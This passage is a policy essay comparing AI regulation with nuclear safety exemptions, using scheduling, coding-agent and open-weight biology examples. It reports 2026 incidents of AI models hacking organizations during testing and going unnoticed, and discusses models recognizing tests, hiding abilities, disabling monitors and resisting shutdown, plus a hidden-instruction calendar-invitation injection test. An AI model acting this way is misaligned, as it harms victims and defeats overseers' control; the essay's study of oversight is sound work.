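*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, is harder to detect than nuclear technology, and changes faster. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even when a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI, because we can learn from why it wouldn't work. The grounds for the Palisades exemption are specific enough to compare with AI one at a time.

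| Ground for relief | Closed reactor | AI model on its developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard falls predictably | Fuel gives off less heat every month | No, though the developer can limit its tools | No, and anyone can add tools |
| There is a worst case | Decay heat limits how fast fuel heats up | Only where permissions reliably limit the damage | None that anyone can calculate |
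| Staff and equipment are ready | Pumps and trained workers | Automatic limits and staff on call | Only those of possible victims and public agencies |
| Public agencies can act | General disaster plans | Some can investigate, fine or order a withdrawal | They can prepare for attacks but can't recall the model |
| An outsider checks | NRC staff repeat key calculations | Partial access for some reviewers | Anyone can test it, but only after release |

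The biggest difference is in the first row. An AI model's weights don't change after release, but its hazard can grow as people give it better tools and learn to use it more skillfully. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking. The hazard can also fall, for example when companies repair the flaws that a model can exploit. But nobody can calculate a model's hazard 12 months ahead the way NRC staff can calculate how hot the fuel will be.

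No one can calculate a worst case for a very capable model. Some proposals instead borrow a numerical limit from nuclear power, but the limits differ. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) cites a yearly meltdown risk below 1 in a million, while *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites 1 in 10,000, which is closer to the NRC's benchmark for damage to a reactor core. Even the looser figure is difficult to confirm from experience alone, because showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years of reactor operation without a meltdown. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but a language model has no parts with comparable failure rates.

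An AI developer might give better evidence than a nuclear plant that its staff and equipment can respond in time. In the NRC's *EP Evaluation of Request by Holtec Decommissioning International, LLC for Exemptions*, agency staff accepted Holtec's statement that two trained workers could get water into the Palisades spent fuel pool in about two hours. Those workers would have no other emergency duties during that time. Under the plant's procedures, they would set up spray nozzles before connecting a fixed pipe, because the area around the pool could become too radioactive to enter. The plant can't drain its pool to test this response, but a developer can repeat its shutdown drills as often as it likes. If staff stopped the test agent in 59 out of 59 drills, the developer could say with 95% confidence that they would succeed at least 95% of the time in similar conditions. A real agent might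 be harder to stop, particularly if it tried to avoid detection.

The incidents of 2026 are a reason to insist on such drills. OpenAI's models spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*, and Hugging Face announced the break-in nearly a week before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in July, although the earliest had happened in April. The models had used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Two of the victims told Anthropic they had not noticed, as Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

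Public agencies mostly acted after the harm was over. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and had to keep its records, and a senator asked both companies for more information, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In October, the European Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU, Bloomberg reports. These inquiries could prevent the next incident, but they don't provide a rapid response like that of a county that can evacuate people within hours. The US government has acted quickly once, when it had Anthropic cut off foreign users in June, but agencies have no standing plan for when to do that again.

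The nuclear case is also weaker on this point than it first appears. NRC staff estimated that dropping formal offsite plans would add little risk, partly because the plans would do little to help an evacuation after the kind of severe earthquake that accounts for most of the danger to fuel pools. That is a fair reason not to pay for the plans, but it also weakens the claim that officials could use the 10 hours well, because an earthquake that defeats a rehearsed evacuation would probably defeat an improvised one too.

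The last ground for lighter safeguards is an outside check. NRC staff ran their own calculations for Palisades and got similar results before the commissioners voted. AI regulators can't yet do the same for most models. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and recommend that governments urgently build up both. Outside testing can also be dangerous. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out.

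### Questions a regulator could ask

The five conditions for relying on slowness can be turned into questions for a developer that wants lighter duties. A sixth question covers the outside check.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What should end the relief |
|---|---|---|
| What is the worst the system could do if its safeguards failed? | Tests with filters off and the best available tools; a full list of permissions | A new tool or permission, or a jump in test scores |
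| How soon would someone able to act know? | The share of planted incidents that staff catch, and how long they take | A real incident that staff find late, or a drop in the share caught |
| Would the response work, and who would carry it out? | Timed, unannounced drills, including at night and on weekends | A failed drill or a cut in staff |
| Could the same event disable the response? | A drill in which the agent has already disabled the monitor or stolen a staff password | A discovery that the system can reach its own off switch |
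| When does the harm become irreversible? | A test that restores damaged data; for weapons or stolen secrets, an analysis of the last useful moment to act | Use in a setting where mistakes are permanent |
| Who outside the company has checked? | An inspector's own tests, with access to the unedited evidence | Loss of that access |

The developer should have to answer these questions, because it has most of the evidence and would benefit from lighter safeguards. It could present its answers as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to British nuclear regulation in 1965. Companies are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system, which suits AI better than a one-time approval.

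It seems fair to make a company that wants lighter safeguards prove that nothing will go wrong, because if it can't, it only has to keep the ordinary safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would place the same burden on a single central project to build very advanced AI, which would have much more at stake. If the project's staff couldn't make a safety case at a set threshold, even because nobody yet knew how, the project would have to stop there.

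Small companies still need protection from paperwork, and a company that makes a spam filter shouldn't have to run night drills. A regulator could use a short screening test to decide which systems face these questions at all. If it wanted to impose heavy duties on a system that passed, the regulator could bear the burden of proof.

Relief for AI should also expire on a fixed date, because a developer's evidence goes out of date as other people's tools and skills improve, even if the developer changes nothing. A regulator could require new tests every six months, and sooner after any of the events in the table. The Palisades exemption had no expiry date and didn't need one, because the fuel would have kept cooling if the plant had stayed closed.

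### A scheduling assistant with 50 million users

Suppose an assistant can read people's calendars, move appointments and send invitations, but can't browse the web, run code or spend money. Its makers host it and can withdraw it within minutes.

A rule based on capability would require very few safeguards for a simple AI system that manages appointments for 50 million people. A rule based on the number of users would treat the system like one of Europe's largest online platforms, and a rule based on speed might also be strict, because a faulty update could reach every user within an hour. If each user has two appointments a day and the update moves 1 in 1,000 of them, it would make 100,000 mistakes in a day. If 1 in 100 of those is a medical appointment, about 1,000 patients could miss one.

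The best safeguards for this system cost little. If the company first tried each update on 1% of users for a day, the same fault would affect about 10 medical appointments instead of 1,000. A log of changes would let users restore their calendars, although it couldn't undo a missed appointment. Heavy security or a bioweapons filter would add almost no protection, so lighter duties are reasonable.

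Whether an AI assistant qualifies for lighter safeguards depends on its permissions. Many narrow products run on a general-purpose model that can do much more than the product needs, so the model's developer should still have to secure its weights and assess its dangerous abilities, whatever the assistant is for. The assistant's makers should have to show that the limits on its permissions hold, for example by sending it a calendar invitation with hidden instructions to forward a user's private appointments. If they later let it read email or make payments, they should have to apply again for lighter safeguards.

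### A coding agent with 300 vetted users

The second system can find and exploit software flaws about as well as a leading expert. Its developer hosts it and has checked the identity of every user.

A rule based on the number of users would barely apply to this system, but a single stolen account or a mistake by the agent could be enough for a serious attack. An agent like this can do harm even during testing, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. A regulator should therefore require a tested barrier and secure weights before the first user gets access.

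Speed matters because it determines whether the developer can rely on its staff to stop the agent in time. If the agent takes two actions a second and an engineer needs 10 minutes to stop it, it can take 1,200 actions before then. An automatic limit that blocked the agent after 20 attempts to reach an unfamiliar system would stop it within 10 seconds, and the engineer could then investigate. The limit would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but 300 professional users can probably tolerate that more easily than millions of ordinary users could.

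The developer could still loosen the filters that stop other users from analyzing malicious software, since these users need the agent for that work. It could also skip public complaint reports. These allowances should end if an account is stolen, the agent gets past its barrier, or the company wants to add users it hasn't vetted.

### An open-weight model with advanced biology skills

Suppose a third developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can guide a trained biologist through difficult laboratory work. Making a weapon would still take months, so a rule based only on time-to-harm might allow lighter safeguards. A rule based on registered users might not apply.

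The months before harm help only if someone notices the misuse. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when people run a model on their own hardware, nobody can detect misuse or enforce the model's safeguards. A DNA supplier might still notice a suspicious order, and a neighbor or police informant might notice something else. But the developer wouldn't control any of these people, so it can't offer them as its own credited response.

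The hazard could also rise after release. In the earlier example of an attack threshold, a model needed safeguards once it more than doubled a person's chance of success. Suppose this model multiplies that chance by 1.5 on the day of release, and better tools raise the multiplier by 30% a year. The multiplier would reach 1.95 after one year and about 2.5 after two, so the model would pass its release test but cross the threshold a little over a year later, when nobody could withdraw it. The developer should test the model with tools somewhat better than today's, and check whether a modest amount of extra training would restore any skills the developer had removed.

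This model shouldn't get lighter safeguards on the grounds that its harms would take a long time to occur. The developer could host it for vetted biologists instead, who would get most of the benefit while the developer could still monitor use and cut people off. Some researchers would lose out, particularly those who can't send confidential data to an outside company or who need to modify the model.

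### Which measure should govern?

| System | Capability alone | Number of users alone | Speed alone | Reasonable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling assistant | Light | Strict | Strict | Light, with gradual updates and an undo log |
| Coding agent | Strict | Light | Strict | Strict security and automatic limits, fewer public duties |
| Open biology model | Strict | Unclear | Light | Strict before release |

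Setting safeguards by capability alone comes closest to the reasonable result, but it would miss the scheduling assistant's need for gradual updates and would treat the biology model the same whether or not it ran on a company's servers.

Taking the strictest verdict in each row would overburden the scheduling assistant. Adding up scores, as carmakers do, would be too lenient, because a low score for speed could partly offset a catastrophic score for severity. Carmakers can accept this more easily because even the worst crash harms a limited number of people.

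Worst-case harm, number of users and speed of harm should each determine different duties. The worst harm the system could do within the permissions that reliably limit it should determine how strong prevention must be. The number of users should determine how much a developer spends on finding and fixing ordinary mistakes. How quickly harm develops should determine whether the regulator can count on people to respond or must require automatic limits. If a harm is irreversible and nobody would detect it in time, safety depends almost entirely on prevention, however slowly the harm develops.

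Some people would dispute this division, mainly over how much to prevent in advance and how much to rely on people to adapt.

### Proportionality

The EU AI Act is the best-known attempt to make AI rules proportionate to risk. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, if the makers meet detailed requirements. Chatbots mainly have to tell people they are talking to a machine, and most other systems, such as spam filters, have no specific duties.

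Teichmann connects the high-risk tier to a principle from British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose regulators value an avoided death at $10 million and treat costs above three times that as grossly disproportionate. A company must then install a $20 million safeguard that would save one life, but not a $50 million one. The principle is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would reject both.

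Proportionate safeguards let inspectors and companies' own safety staff concentrate on the greatest dangers. An inspector who spends a week on a spam filter has less time for a model that might help someone make a weapon. Needless rules may also make companies take the necessary ones less seriously.

Critics can reply that nobody can compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit without knowing how much it reduces the risk, and for a rare catastrophe that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The tiers also depend on a system's use, and a general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act has separate duties for such models. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments may weaken their risk thresholds in the name of national security and end up with unreliable AI in critical infrastructure, where it makes the country less secure. Proportionate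 rules need some protection against this, such as requiring regulators to publish their reasons whenever they change a threshold.

### Precaution and the value of waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle but defends a limited form of it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a general rule against taking risks gives no guidance, because inaction is risky too. For example, banning a new drug protects people from its side effects but not from the disease it treats. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argued that governments should sometimes pay extra to avoid harms that are catastrophic or impossible to undo, much as people pay for insurance.

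The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a more exact reason in 1974. If people expect to learn more and one choice is irreversible, keeping the other choice open has value in itself. This *option value* exists even for someone who is not averse to risk.

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now, or host the model for a year and then decide whether to publish. Publishing would bring $100 million a year in extra benefits for three years. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing would do $2 billion of harm whether the developer published now or later.

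- If the developer publishes now, the expected result is $300 million − 10% × $2 billion = $100 million.
- If it waits, learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, and publishes only a safe one, the expected result is 90% × $200 million = $180 million.

Publishing now is better than never publishing, and waiting a year is better still, but only if the developer learns something during that year. If its tests would catch a share *d* of dangerous models and never flagged a safe one, waiting would be worth $180 million × *d*, and the tests would have to catch more than about 56% of dangerous models to justify the delay.

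A critic could therefore accept the mathematics and still doubt that current tests are good enough, since models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Waiting also loses much of its value if another company publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. The harm could then happen anyway, and the first developer would have given up a year of benefits for little. But these replies are weakest for a model that is well ahead of anything people can already download.

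### Resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies often try too hard to anticipate dangers. He thought people can't predict most of what will go wrong, so they waste money preparing for the wrong dangers. He preferred resilience, the ability to cope with a danger once it appears and to learn from it. He considered small failures useful because they teach people how to avoid larger ones.

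Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar argument to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They compare AI with older programs that automatically search software for flaws. Although these programs have long outperformed people in some ways and anyone could download them, governments did not ban them, and defenders made them part of routine testing. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not the buyer used AI.

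They object to restricting models mainly because the approach depends on a single barrier. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train a model, the barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it will have few other defenses prepared. Restrictions also burden companies and ordinary users who have done nothing wrong. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit encryption software because criminals might use it. It later reversed most of those limits, and encryption now protects online banking.

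The case for resilience is strong when a society can survive the first failure. A company can restore a deleted database and fix the flaw that let the agent delete it. But a pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone learned from it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government is not very good at the coordinated work that resilience requires. A regulator that relaxes a safeguard because hospitals could improve their defenses is relying on improvements that hospitals haven't made yet.

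Resilience can work alongside restrictions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called adaptation a crucial complement to changing what models can do. Kapoor and Narayanan also allow that limiting access may help in the short run.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner tries to combine the two approaches. Once one company has developed a dangerous AI ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments would at first have to watch only a few large facilities, but eventually anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She therefore expects permanent restrictions on a given AI ability to become more intrusive and less effective.

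Instead, she would use the time before the ability spreads, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*. Governments could spend it improving the security of power grids, stockpiling masks or screening DNA orders. They could lengthen it by delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

A buffer has a time margin, just as an accident does. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability in January and an open model matches it nine months later. If testers need two months to recognize the ability, seven months remain before the open release. If hospitals then need 18 months to replace their most vulnerable systems, they will be exposed for 11 months. Delaying the open release by a year would let them finish with a month to spare. If testers instead forecast the ability three months before it appeared, hospitals could start five months earlier, but without the delay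 they would still be exposed for six months.

This suggests that lighter safeguards for an open release should depend on whether the defenses are ready, not on how many months have passed. The Glasswing partners had a head start of several months, but most of the flaws they found still had no patch. Toner warns that the buffer may be too short or the defenses too hard to build. She also doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have little experience with machines more capable than themselves.

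### Uniform strictness or a pause

Others would not allow lighter safeguards for the strongest models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes graded requirements for ordinary systems but a fixed limit for the most powerful. The requirements depend on how many of three traits a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with none would face no requirements. One with two would need a national authority to approve an estimate that its risk of major harm is below a set level.

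A system with all three would need a mathematical proof that people could control it, including proof that it would never resist being turned off. The institute would also prohibit any model trained with more than 10^27 operations until countries agreed to lift the limit. At the chip speed and price used earlier, that much training would cost about $1.4 billion.

The best argument for a fixed limit is that any easing of safeguards requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is. If the most capable models can hide their abilities or recognize tests, that judgment is least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm. A fixed limit also makes it harder for a company to argue that its model is an exception. Aviation regulators took a similar approach in March 2019, when they grounded every 737 MAX after the second crash instead of judging each aircraft separately.

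One objection is that better training methods would soon make the limit outdated, as they do the compute thresholds in current laws. The required proof is also a long way off. AI has become much better at writing mathematical proofs, but someone would first have to define "controllable" precisely enough to prove it about a system that acts in the real world.

A pause could also fail if some countries ignored it, and it would delay useful research in medicine and other fields. Supporters can answer that large training runs need huge data centers, which are easier to find than copies of a finished model. But even if everyone obeyed it, a pause would make AI safer only if researchers used the time to improve their tests and controls and governments used it to prepare.
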